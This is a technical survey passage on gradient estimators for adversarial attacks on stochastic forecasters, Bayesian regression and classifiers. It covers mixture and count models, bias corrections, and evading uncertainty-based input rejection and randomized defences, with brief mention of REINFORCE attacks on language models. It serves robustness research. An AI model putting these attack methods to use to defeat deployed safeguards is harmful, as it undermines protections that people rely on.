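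The score-function estimator works without modification, because the network outputs the log-probability of every bin. It is unbiased and can use the leave-one-out baseline, which *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) credits to Kool and colleagues (2019). Fine bins hardly change its variance. In the earlier example of tomorrow's price, where the standard deviation is 1, the variance with a baseline of 100 would still be about 2 per sample.

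The alternatives use the slope of the statistic and of the network that processes each draw. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation starts from an exact way to sample a category. The program adds independent random numbers $G_k$ from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities and picks the category with the largest total. The relaxation replaces this choice with a set of weights:

$$z_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

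The relaxed sample puts nearly all its weight on one category at a low temperature $\tau$ and blends several at a higher one. The attacker passes the blend to the rest of the forecaster and differentiates through it. The resulting gradient is biased because the real forecaster never produces blends. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier, as with the sigmoid. Wagner and colleagues point out that this relaxation is a special case of smoothing an if-statement.

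The straight-through estimator keeps the real sample when running the forecaster and changes only the backward pass. As *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains, it treats the derivative of the sampled category with respect to the probabilities as the identity matrix. To see what this leaves out, write the true gradient as a sum over pairs of categories:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\chi] = \sum_{i,j}\big(\chi(v_i)-\chi(v_j)\big)\,p_j\,\nabla p_i.$$

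*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) shows that straight-through gives an unbiased estimate of this sum if we replace each difference with its linear approximation $\chi'(v_j)(v_i-v_j)$. It is therefore exact if the statistic, including everything the forecaster does after the draw, is linear in the sampled value. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) introduces ReinMax, a variant that is accurate to second order without second derivatives.

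*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) introduced the finite-order relaxation, which multiplies the slope $\chi'(y)$ by a weight that depends on the sampled value. The weights make the estimator exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree.

A draw with only two outcomes shows the biases. Let $y$ be 1 with probability $p = 0.2$ and otherwise 0, and take the gradient with respect to the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The statistics $y$, $y^2$ and $y^3$ are identical for the two possible outcomes, so the true gradient is 0.16 for all three. The average estimates are:

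| Estimator | $y$ | $y^2$ | $y^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.138 | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Straight-through, $\tau = 1$ | 0.160 | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| Finite-order, degree 2 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.240 |

The last three estimators depend on the statistic's slope, which has no effect on the real forecast because $y$ is always 0 or 1. With only two outcomes, an attacker could rewrite the statistic as a linear function, which would make the straight-through estimator unbiased. The attacker can't do this in a longer forecast, because the network determines how later steps depend on the draw.

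Binned inputs are a separate obstacle. According to Zhang and colleagues, the forecasters Chronos and TabPFN-TS discretise their inputs, which limits an attacker's access to gradients. A small change that leaves a past price in the same bin does not change the bin's label or the probabilities that depend on it, so even the score-function estimator can return zero. They report gradient attacks on only the other four models in their main comparison. They attacked Chronos with a random search, which raised its error by 5% to 111% depending on the dataset. A gradient attack that worked around the bins might do much better, so these figures are not good evidence that Chronos is robust.

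### Counts and the finite-order relaxation

When DeepAR forecasts counts, it samples them from a negative binomial distribution. He and Wu designed their method mainly for count distributions such as this one and the simpler Poisson.

The paper first proves that no weighting of slopes can give the exact gradient of the expected value for every smooth statistic of a discrete variable. A smooth function can have a flat peak of height 1 at one possible count and fall to 0 before the neighbouring counts. Its slope is then zero at every count, so any weighting of its slopes also gives zero. But its expected value is the probability of that count, which can change with the input.

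They therefore require exactness only for polynomials up to degree $D$. Many weights satisfy this, and they choose the one with the smallest average square. For a Poisson count $Z$ with mean $\lambda$, the degree-2 estimate of the gradient with respect to $\log\lambda$ is

$$\frac{Z+\lambda}{2}\,\chi'(Z).$$

The forecaster still samples real counts, and there is no temperature to tune. If the statistic is the count itself and $\lambda = 10$, the true gradient is 10 and this estimate has a variance of 2.5, compared with 210 for the score-function estimator with a baseline of 10. For the cube of the count at $\lambda = 1$, the degree-2 estimate is biased, averaging 10.5 when the true gradient is 10.

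He and Wu compared the estimators by training models with hidden random counts. For a model of neural activity, they ran each method 30 times on the same synthetic data and scored the fit (higher is better). The degree-2 and degree-3 versions both averaged −330.6, compared with −331.9 for Gumbel-softmax at its best temperature and −333.2 for the score-function estimator. Individual runs varied by about 1. On image data, the degree-3 version did better than ReinMax in all six comparisons.

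A higher degree is not always better. The degree-2 version beat the degree-3 version on some tasks and lost to it on others, and the variance of the degree-4 weight grows without bound as the Poisson mean approaches zero. ReinMax also did better on one measure for a collection of newsgroup posts, although He and Wu suspect that its bias happened to help.

None of these experiments tests an attack on a forecaster. In a ten-day forecast, the first count affects the rest through nine more steps of the network, and a quadratic may approximate that effect poorly. He and Wu's bound on the bias depends on the derivative one order above the chosen degree, which can be large for a steep statistic. For an indicator such as "at least 15 items sold", the slope is zero and so is the estimate. An attacker can use the finite-order method to target expected sales, but needs the score-function estimator or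 a smoothed statistic to target the chance of selling out.

### Mixture densities

A forecaster may predict a mixture of several Gaussians. For example, tomorrow's price might have a 50% chance of coming from a Gaussian centred on 90, if there is a crash, and a 50% chance of coming from one centred on 100. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) describes such a model as drawing a component first and then a value from that component's Gaussian. The network computes the weights $w_k$, means and standard deviations from the input. Dang-Nhu and colleagues left mixtures out of their attack.

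Simple reparametrization differentiates the draw from the chosen component, but not the earlier draw that chooses the component. Let $w$ be the probability of the crash component. The expected price is $100 - 10w$, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is −10. If a program chooses the component by checking whether a uniform random number is below $w$, the pathwise gradient with respect to $w$ is 0, because the check is a threshold. The attacker would find perturbations that move the two means but miss those that make a crash more likely.

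Graves (2016), in *Stochastic Backpropagation through Mixture Density Distributions*, solved this by differentiating the cumulative distribution of the whole mixture, without reference to the component that produced the sample. The formula is the same as for the gamma distribution. With two components, $F = wF_1 + (1-w)F_2$ and

$$\frac{dy}{dw} = -\frac{F_1(y)-F_2(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $q$ is the density of the mixture. Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih (2018), in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, generalised this approach and showed how to compute the derivatives automatically. For outputs with several dimensions, the weights have to be updated after each one. An autoregressive forecaster draws one value at a time, so an attacker can use the formula above at each step.

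The estimate is unbiased for smooth statistics, but its variance depends heavily on how far apart the components are. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and equal weights, and their means differ by 2, the variance is 0.38, compared with 2.9 for the score-function estimator with the expected price as its baseline. When the means are 90 and 100, the variance is about 450,000, compared with about 4 for the score-function estimator. Increasing $w$ moves samples from around 100 to around 90 through an almost empty gap. Halfway across, the density is about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $dy/dw$ is about −670,000. Most batches contain no sample from the gap, and the estimate is then much too small in magnitude.

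Another option is to sum over the components instead of sampling one. The attacker draws a value $y_k$ from each and computes

$$\sum_k\big(\chi(y_k)\,\nabla_\delta\,w_k + w_k\,\nabla_\delta\,\chi(y_k)\big).$$

In the crash example, using the same noise for both components gives a gradient of exactly −10 with respect to $w$. But each day multiplies the number of branches by the number of components, and Figurnov and colleagues consider this growth prohibitive for long chains. Three components over ten days give 59,049 branches for a single set of noise draws.

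When the components are well separated and the forecast is long, combining the two basic estimators is probably the best choice. The attacker uses the score-function estimator for the choice of component and the pathwise estimator for the Gaussian draw. The combined estimator is unbiased for a smooth statistic, needs only one path per sample, and has a variance of about 4 in the crash example.

### The model's distribution and the attacker's

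Language models also sample from categories, and Geisler and colleagues tested them with an objective based on the expected score of sampled responses. The expectation is over the model's own outputs, as it is for a forecaster.

Some other attacks use the same score-function formula for a different expectation. In *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's own program proposes random changes to a text, and the average runs over those proposals. The two gradients are

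$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid x+\delta)}[\chi(y)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a_\theta(\delta)}[r(x+\delta)],$$

where $a_\theta$ is the attacker's distribution over perturbations and $r$ is a score for the result. In the first, the randomness belongs to the model, and the attacker must differentiate the model's log-probabilities or its samples. In the second, the attacker differentiates only the log-probability of the proposals. The model can be deterministic, and the attacker needs only to query it.

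The second gradient therefore remains usable when a forecaster rounds its inputs, provided that some proposals are large enough to move a price into another bin. However, it describes how to improve a distribution of perturbations, not how the expected output changes at one input. If the forecaster is also random, each score $r$ is a noisy average over sampled forecasts, so the gradient estimate varies with both the sampled proposals and the sampled forecasts.

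## Objectives that are not plain averages, and the bias they cause

The estimators described so far estimate the gradient of a single expected value, but an attack's objective often multiplies or divides several expected values. The obvious estimate of its gradient, called the plug-in gradient, replaces each expected value with a sample average. It is generally biased even if every average is unbiased, because the mean of a product or ratio is usually not the product or ratio of the means.

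### Squared distance to a target

The squared distance between the expected statistic and a target $t$ already has this problem, since its gradient multiplies $\mathbb{E}[\chi]-t$ by $\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi]$.

Suppose the attacker draws one batch of $L$ samples with the pathwise method, computes their average $\bar\chi$ and backpropagates from $(\bar\chi-t)^2$. For fixed noise this loss is an ordinary function of $\delta$, so backpropagation gives its exact gradient. Averaged over all possible batches, the result is the gradient of the expected loss, which is

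$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar\chi-t)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\chi]-t\big)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\chi)}{L}.$$

The attacker is therefore minimising the squared distance plus an extra term that favours perturbations with less variable outputs.

In the toy forecaster, $y_2$ has variance $4u^2+3$, so the bias of the gradient is $8u/L$. At $u = 1$ this is $8/L$, or 0.16 with 50 samples. For a target of 5 the true gradient is $-12$, so the error is about 1%. But the bias has the same direction at every step, so it changes where the attack ends up. Without a penalty on the perturbation, the attack should stop at $u = 2$, where the expected output is 5. The bias makes it stop where the expected output is $5 - 2/L$, which is 4.96 with 50 samples per step, 4 with two and 3 with one.

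The score-function estimator is also biased. If its baseline is the expected statistic, the bias is exactly twice as large, or $16/L$ in this example. With either estimator, the bias disappears if the perturbation shifts the outputs without changing their variance.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues say they differentiate through the Monte Carlo estimate, which suggests they used one batch for both factors. With 50 samples, this probably made little difference to their share-price results. If daily returns are independent with a standard deviation of 2%, the extra term for a ten-day return is about 0.00008, which is the squared distance for a miss of 0.9 percentage points. Only changes in this term affect the attack.

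### Two batches, or one corrected batch

Arce and colleagues remove the bias by drawing two independent batches at each step. They estimate the expected statistic from one and its gradient from the other, then multiply the results. The mean of a product of independent estimates is the product of their means, so the estimate is unbiased for any batch sizes. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, split their samples in half for the same reason. Their attacker deletes or duplicates training observations and does not change the model's inputs.

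Splitting the samples adds noise. In the toy forecaster at $u = 1$ with a target of 5, two batches of 25 give a gradient with a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with 1.1 for one shared batch of 50. An attacker who uses the pathwise estimator can keep the shared batch and correct the loss instead:

$$(\bar\chi-t)^2 - \frac{s^2}{L}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\chi(y^l)-\bar\chi\big)^2.$$

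The sample variance $s^2$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(\chi)$, so the second term cancels the unwanted one on average. Backpropagating from the corrected loss gives an unbiased gradient, and its standard deviation is still about 1.1. To leading order in $1/L$, this correction is never noisier than splitting the same samples into two equal batches.

### Why a quantile needs a different objective

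A quantile is not the expected value of a fixed function, but Arce and colleagues include quantiles among their examples when they say their attack applies to any expectation under the predictive distribution. *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for intractable distributions* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses quantiles as an example of a quantity that depends on a distribution without being an expectation.

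The median, for example, is not the expected value of any fixed function $g$ of the output. If it were, then $g(0) = 0$, because an output that is always 0 has a median of 0, and likewise $g(10) = 10$. An output that is 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0 would then have a median of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, but its median is 10.

The attacker can avoid this problem by targeting a probability instead of the quantile. To move the 95% quantile to a price $t$, the attacker brings the probability of a price at or below $t$ to 0.95. That probability is the expected value of an indicator, so the attacker can estimate its gradient with the score-function estimator or a smoothed threshold.

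### Forecasts that depend on an observation

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attack forecasts conditional on a future event. For example, a user might ask for the expected price on day five, given that the price on day ten will be at least 3. Such forecasts can fill in readings from a failed sensor, incorporate a belief about the future or price a barrier option.

Let $z$ stand for the observation. The forecaster samples paths without regard to $z$, then gives each path a weight $w_l = q(z\mid x, y^l)$, the probability of the observation given that path:

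$$\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)\mid x,z] \approx \frac{\sum_l \chi(y^l)\,w_l}{\sum_l w_l}.$$

If the observation is an exact price on day ten, the forecaster samples only the first nine days, and the weight is the Gaussian density of that price on day ten.

For the attack, they write each path as a function of $\delta$ and fixed noise, then differentiate the whole ratio. The weights also depend on $\delta$, so backpropagation has to go through them. This can fail for an observation such as "at least 3". If the forecaster samples all ten days, each weight is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. As with a threshold on the final price, integrating out the last draw makes the weights smooth.

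In the experiment, the attacker targeted the expected five-day return, given that the price on day ten was 1.0008 times the last known price. The researchers chose this value to keep buy and sell decisions roughly balanced. The pathwise attack succeeded in about 80% of cases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They describe this as very similar to the result without an observation.

The weighted average is a ratio of two sample averages, so both it and its gradient are biased. According to *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024), the bias and mean squared error of such averages are of order $1/L$. Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, reduce the bias by repeatedly resampling from the same weighted samples, with essentially the same amount of computation and without increasing the variance.

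An unlikely observation causes more trouble, because a few paths then get most of the weight. Take a forecaster with $y_1 = u+\eta_1$ and $y_2 = y_1+\eta_2$, where both noise terms are standard normal, and suppose we observe $y_2$. At $u = 0$, if the observed value is 0, 50 weighted samples are worth about 43 ordinary ones by the usual measure of effective sample size. If the observed value is 3, they are worth only about ten.

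### A score-function estimator for conditional forecasts

Dang-Nhu and colleagues did not test the score-function estimator on conditional forecasts because they judged it overly complex. The estimator requires the gradient of $\log q(y\mid x+\delta, z)$, which contains the overall probability of the observation, $q(z\mid x+\delta)$. That probability is an integral over all possible paths, and estimating its gradient might take another round of sampling.

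The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that the existing samples are enough. Let $s = \nabla_\delta\log q(y,z\mid x+\delta)$ be the score of the path and the observation together. The conditional expectation is a ratio $N/D$, with

$$N = \int \chi(y)\,q(y,z\mid x+\delta)\,dy, \qquad D = \int q(y,z\mid x+\delta)\,dy.$$

By the log-derivative identity, $\nabla N/D = \mathbb{E}[\chi s\mid z]$ and $\nabla D/D = \mathbb{E}[s\mid z]$. The quotient rule then gives

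$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi\mid z] = \frac{\nabla N}{D}-\frac{N}{D}\,\frac{\nabla D}{D} = \mathbb{E}[\chi s\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[\chi\mid z]\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid z] = \mathrm{Cov}(\chi, s\mid z).$$

The gradient is therefore the covariance between the statistic and the joint score, given the observation. Statisticians use similar identities to study how sensitive Bayesian models are to their assumptions. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) gives a general version. Ohkubo and Iba (2026), in *PosCoSeA*, use the same numerator-and-denominator argument to find how a posterior mean changes when the weight of one training observation changes. Naveiro and colleagues use the resulting formula to choose which observations to delete.

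With the weights scaled to sum to 1, written $\tilde w_l$, and the weighted average of the statistic written $\bar\chi_w$, the estimate is

$$\sum_l \tilde w_l\,\big(\chi(y^l)-\bar\chi_w\big)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y^l,z\mid x+\delta).$$

The attacker treats the weights, statistics and sampled values as constants. If the observation is a price on day ten, the log-probability is that of a ten-day path ending at the observed price, so the forecaster can compute it exactly as in training. The weighted average also serves as a baseline.

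The two-step forecaster above gives a simple check. If we observe $y_2=v$, then $y_1$ is Gaussian with mean $(u+v)/2$ and variance $1/2$, so the gradient of its mean with respect to $u$ is $1/2$. The joint score is $y_1-u$, and its covariance with $y_1$ given $y_2=v$ is the variance of $y_1$, which is also $1/2$.

This estimator still has a bias of order $1/L$, and it is probably noisier than the pathwise estimator for a smooth statistic such as the return. But it also works if the statistic jumps or the weights are all 0 or 1. In the second case, the attacker discards the paths that contradict the observation.

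### Moving the whole predictive distribution

An attacker may want to change more than one expected value, for instance to make a forecast both higher and less certain. For this purpose, Arce and colleagues let the attacker specify a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$. The attack minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the model's posterior predictive distribution:

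$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\big[\log\pi_A(y)-\log q(y\mid x+\delta)\big].$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Its first term does not depend on the perturbation, so the attacker draws outcomes from the target distribution and tries to make the model assign them a high probability. This resembles ordinary training, except that the attacker changes the input and keeps the model fixed.

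A Bayesian model's predictive density is an average over parameter values $\theta$, which come from the posterior distribution. The logarithm of that average leads to a ratio of expectations:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{KL} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\delta\,q(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[q(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\big]}\right].$$

Using independent batches for the numerator and denominator does not remove the bias, because the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate is not an unbiased estimate of the reciprocal. In *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs*, Goda, Hironaka and colleagues (2020) had the same kind of ratio when choosing the most informative experiment. They showed that, under some conditions, the bias of the plug-in gradient is of order $1/M$ for $M$ parameter draws.

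With few draws, the bias can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose a model predicts $y = \theta x$ plus standard normal noise, and the posterior of $\theta$ is also standard normal. The predictive distribution then has mean 0 and variance $1+x^2$. An attacker who starts at $x = 1$ and wants a variance of 4 should increase $x$ to $\sqrt3$, and the true gradient of the KL divergence at $x = 1$ is $-0.5$. With a single parameter draw per estimate, the average plug-in gradient is $+1$. The attack would therefore move towards $x = 0$ and make the model more certain.

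If the model's owner has stored a fixed list of parameter draws and always averages over that list, the predictive distribution is a finite average. The attacker can then compute both parts of the ratio exactly by running the model once for each stored draw. Sampling is necessary only if the list is too long for this or the model draws new parameters for every forecast.

### An unbiased estimate from a randomly chosen correction

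Arce and colleagues adapted a method from Goda and colleagues that removes the bias without using a huge number of draws at every step. Write $g_M(y)$ for the plug-in ratio with $M$ draws, including the minus sign. Choose an initial number of draws $M_0$ and double it at each level, so that $M_\ell = M_0 2^\ell$. The exact gradient is the biased estimate at level 0 plus infinitely many corrections:

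$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}[g_{M_0}] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[g_{M_\ell}-g_{M_{\ell-1}}\big].$$

The attacker picks one term of this sum at random and scales it up to make up for the terms left out. Rhee and Glynn (2012), in *A new approach to unbiased estimation for SDE's*, used this idea to simulate random processes in continuous time, where the bias comes from dividing time into steps. One estimate for the attack works as follows:

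1. Draw an outcome $y$ from the target distribution.
2. Choose a level $\ell$ with probability $\omega_\ell$, proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$ for some constant $\tau$.
3. Draw $M_\ell$ parameter values and compute the ratio from all of them.
4. At level 0, use this ratio as the term $\Delta_0$. At any higher level, split the draws into halves A and B, compute the ratio for each, and set $\Delta_\ell = g_{\text{all}} - \tfrac12(g_A+g_B)$.
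5. Return $\Delta_\ell/\omega_\ell$.

The mean of the result is $\sum_\ell\omega_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell]/\omega_\ell$. The probabilities $\omega_\ell$ cancel, which leaves the full sum $\sum_\ell\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell]$. The attacker can average several estimates to reduce the noise.

Using both halves in the fourth step makes the corrections much smaller. The numerator computed from all the draws is the average of the two halves' numerators, and the same is true of the denominator, so $\Delta_\ell$ would be zero if the ratio were a linear function of the two. Only the effect of the ratio's curvature remains, so the typical correction shrinks like $1/M_\ell$. Subtracting the ratio computed from just one half would give a correction that shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{M_\ell}$.

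Suppose the mean square of the correction falls like $2^{-\beta\ell}$. The estimate then has finite variance if $\tau < \beta$ and finite expected computation if $\tau > 1$. Using one half gives $\beta = 1$, so no $\tau$ satisfies both conditions. Using both halves can raise $\beta$ to as much as 2, and Goda and colleagues measured about 1.64 in a test problem.

With $M_0 = 1$ and their choice of $\tau = 1.5$, the levels look like this:

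| Level | Parameter draws | Probability | Factor $1/\omega_\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.9% | 35 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.13% | 792 |

Each estimate takes only 2.21 draws on average. But the number of draws has infinite variance unless $\tau$ is above 2, and the gradient estimate is guaranteed to have finite variance only if $\tau$ is below 2. An attacker can therefore expect an occasional very slow step. Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024), in *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions*, found the same trade-off in earlier methods for removing bias from logarithms, where either the estimate or its computing time could have infinite variance. They instead cut off a Taylor series at a random point, which also works for the inverse of an expectation. They note that such methods tend to be very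 sensitive to their settings and propose automatic ways to choose them.

The best level probabilities depend on the size of the corrections, which the attacker does not know in advance. A formula in *Error analysis and optimal sample allocation for randomized unbiased estimation* (He and Zheng, 2026) implies that $\tau$ should be close to $(\beta+1)/2$ at high levels. This gives 1.5 for $\beta = 2$ and 1.32 for the measured $\beta$ of 1.64. He and Zheng note that users rarely achieve the best possible efficiency, because they must estimate the sizes of the corrections from trial samples. Arce and colleagues chose $\tau$ by rule of thumb.

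### Where the guarantee can fail

Goda and colleagues proved that the variance is finite when outcomes are drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. The attacker instead draws them from a target distribution that may be much wider. Their proof requires that, for a typical outcome, no small group of parameter values accounts for most of the predictive density. Formally, the ratio $q(y\mid x,\theta)/q(y\mid x)$ must have a finite moment of some order above 2.

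In the example with one parameter and a target variance of 4, this condition fails whenever $x^2$ is between about 0.22 and 2.28. The attack starts inside this range, at $x = 1$, and has to leave it to reach $x^2 = 3$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimator may still work there. The proof also assumes that the score is bounded, which is not true for Gaussian models.

Arce and colleagues plotted histograms of their gradient estimates for a small regression model whose true gradient is known, and found them consistent with no bias. This is reassuring about the mean, but a histogram is a poor test for rare, extremely large values.

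Unbiasedness also requires exact posterior samples. Many Bayesian models use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates parameter values one after another, and the distribution of these values approaches the posterior only gradually. Wang and Wang remove the resulting bias by running pairs of chains until they meet, then using the corrected estimates in a multilevel scheme.

An attacker can often avoid the ratio by targeting a few chosen moments instead of the whole distribution. Naveiro and colleagues take this approach, arguing that attackers rarely care about every aspect of a distribution. For a forecast, an attacker could minimise the squared distances of the expected output and the expected squared output from their target values. Meeting both targets fixes the mean and variance. The gradient contains only products, so two independent batches or one corrected batch are enough to avoid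 bias.

### Results on regression models

Arce and colleagues tested both attacks on linear regression, starting with synthetic data. The best way to change the predicted mean in this model is to move the input along the vector of estimated coefficients. The sampling-based attack came close to this exact solution for every perturbation size.

However, the reported sizes do not fit the model as described. With true coefficients of $-1$ and 2, a perturbation of length 0.2 can change the mean by at most about 0.45, yet the paper reports a rise from $-0.5$ to 1.9.

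They then attacked models of wine quality, the heating needs of buildings and Californian house prices. The first attack aimed for a mean equal to twice the average outcome in the training data. The second aimed for a Gaussian distribution with twice the original mean and four times the original variance. Lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

| Data | Error from target mean: no attack | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | KL divergence: no attack | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
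|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Heating | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The housing model was the easiest to attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the average distance from the target mean fell from 2.27 to 0.36. The attack also increased the error against the true house prices from 0.80 to 2.31. The attack's KL divergence was slightly higher at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ than at 0.2, although a looser limit cannot make the best attack worse. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that the optimiser did not always find the best perturbation.

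These models test the estimators only mildly, because conjugate priors give the predictive mean a formula and the first attack did not need sampling. The published algorithm for that attack uses the score-function estimator without a baseline. For the wine data, where scores average about 6 and the prediction error is about 0.9, omitting the baseline would make the variance of the gradient with respect to the predicted mean more than 20 times as large as necessary. Arce and colleagues mention that the pathwise estimator would reduce the variance for linear regression.

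Raising the variance without changing the mean was much harder. The predictive variance in linear regression is the variance of the noise, which the input does not affect, plus a term for uncertainty about the coefficients. With 1,000 training observations and unrelated features, the second term is tiny, so changing the input can barely raise the variance. With ten observations, the attack increased the variance, mostly by moving inputs away from the training data, but fell short of the target at $\varepsilon = 1$. It also had some success with 1,000 observations when the two features had a correlation of 0.98, because the separate effect of each feature is then hard to estimate.

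### A winery that misreports its measurements

To test a model without a formula, Arce and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements. In their example, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency to raise the wine's expected market value, which grows as $\exp(y^2/100)$, where $y$ is the quality. The attack raised the expected value from about 1.4 to the target of 3 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

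A one-step attack based on the fast gradient sign method needed a larger $\varepsilon$ and gave less stable results, even though, as described, it had an advantage. It changes each of the 11 measurements by $\varepsilon$, so the perturbation has length $3.3\varepsilon$.

In another test, the attacker tried to double the mean quality and quadruple its variance. At $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 0.9.

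The network has a single hidden layer of three units, so the experiment is weak evidence about large models. The attack might also be easy to notice. If we ignore production costs, an expected value of 3 corresponds to a quality of about 10.5, while the scores in the data range from 3 to 8. One published perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ changes a measurement from 0.006 to $-0.127$. If the researchers scaled the measurements from 0 to 1, as the published values suggest, the new value is below the lowest in the data and a simple range check would catch it.

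The choice of norm affects how many measurements the winery has to falsify. With a limit of 0.3 on the Euclidean length of the change, the attack altered all 11 measurements. With the same limit on the sum of the absolute changes, it altered only six, and one of them accounted for more than half of the total change. Arce and colleagues suggest protecting such influential measurements first.

### Making a classifier confident or uncertain

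Some systems use a classifier's uncertainty to reject inputs unlike its training data. Arce and colleagues attacked this safeguard in a Bayesian network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is highest when the network assigns all ten digits equal probability. Without an attack, entropy was usually low for digits and higher for images from notMNIST, a dataset of the letters A to J.

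The attacker tried to make the network uncertain about digits and confident about letters. Entropy measures uncertainty, but it is not the expected value of a fixed function because it contains the logarithm of the predictive distribution. To make the network uncertain about digits, the attacker therefore used the class label as the statistic, written as a list with a 1 for the sampled class and 0 for the others. The expected value of this list is the list of class probabilities, and the attacker set the target to one tenth for every class.

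Perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ greatly increased the entropy for digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this size is equivalent to changing every pixel by less than 2% of its range. Making the network confident about letters was harder, but at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the attack almost eliminated the difference in entropy between letters and digits. In a test on equal numbers of both, the researchers measured accuracy on only the images with the lowest entropy. The attack sharply reduced this accuracy, however many images they kept.

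The attack on the full distribution used a uniform target for digits and a target that put all the probability on one class for letters. It was better than the first attack at making the network uncertain about digits, and roughly as good at making it confident about letters. This network was also small, with two hidden layers of ten units each.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

The remaining experiments tested attackers who lack some information about the model. Using the wine network and the target value of 3, Arce and colleagues computed perturbations on a substitute model and applied them to the real one. An attacker who had the training data but did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. The average errors from the target at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ were:

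- 0.43 for an attacker who knew only the seven most informative measurements
- 0.73 for one who had a third of the training data
- 1.36 for one who knew only the seven least informative measurements

For the attack on the full distribution, only the attacker with the least informative measurements did much worse than the fully informed one.

The results for linear regression on synthetic data were less favourable to the attacker, who had different training data from the same source and assumed a different prior. Attacks on the mean worked about as well as they did with full knowledge up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but clearly worse beyond that. Attempts to quadruple the variance without changing the mean failed for every perturbation size. A likely reason is that the predicted mean depends on coefficients that can be estimated from any good dataset, while the uncertainty about them depends on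 which observations the model's owner collected.

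## Models with random weights or random noise, and how many samples an attack needs

For a classifier with random weights, dropout or noisy inputs, the attacker can average ordinary gradients, one per random draw, because the perturbation does not affect the distribution of the draws. The attacker still has to choose which average to differentiate and how many draws to use. Several research groups got one or both of these choices wrong and reported that random models were far more robust than they are.

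### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the standard method to fool classifiers through a camera. An adversarial image often stops working when someone prints it and photographs it from a new angle. They therefore looked for a perturbation that works on average over random transformations $t$, such as rotations, changes in lighting and camera noise. With $k$ for the class that the attacker wants, they maximised

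$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P(k\mid t(x+\delta))\big]$$

minus a penalty for visible changes. At each step they averaged the gradients over newly drawn transformations, and they named the method expectation over transformation.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test of 1,000 altered images, each under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time. Poses of 3D objects take longer to compute, so for those the attack averaged over 40 poses per step and reused some from the previous step, replacing at least eight each time. The paper also describes a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

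Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the same method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to attack classifiers that add randomness as a defence. They treat this randomness as one form of gradient obfuscation, in which the attacker has no useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist.

One of these defences switches off random units in each layer. Its inventors had tested it against an attack that took one step, based on one random draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used many steps with ten draws per step, and reduced its accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, while changing each pixel by at most 3% of its range.

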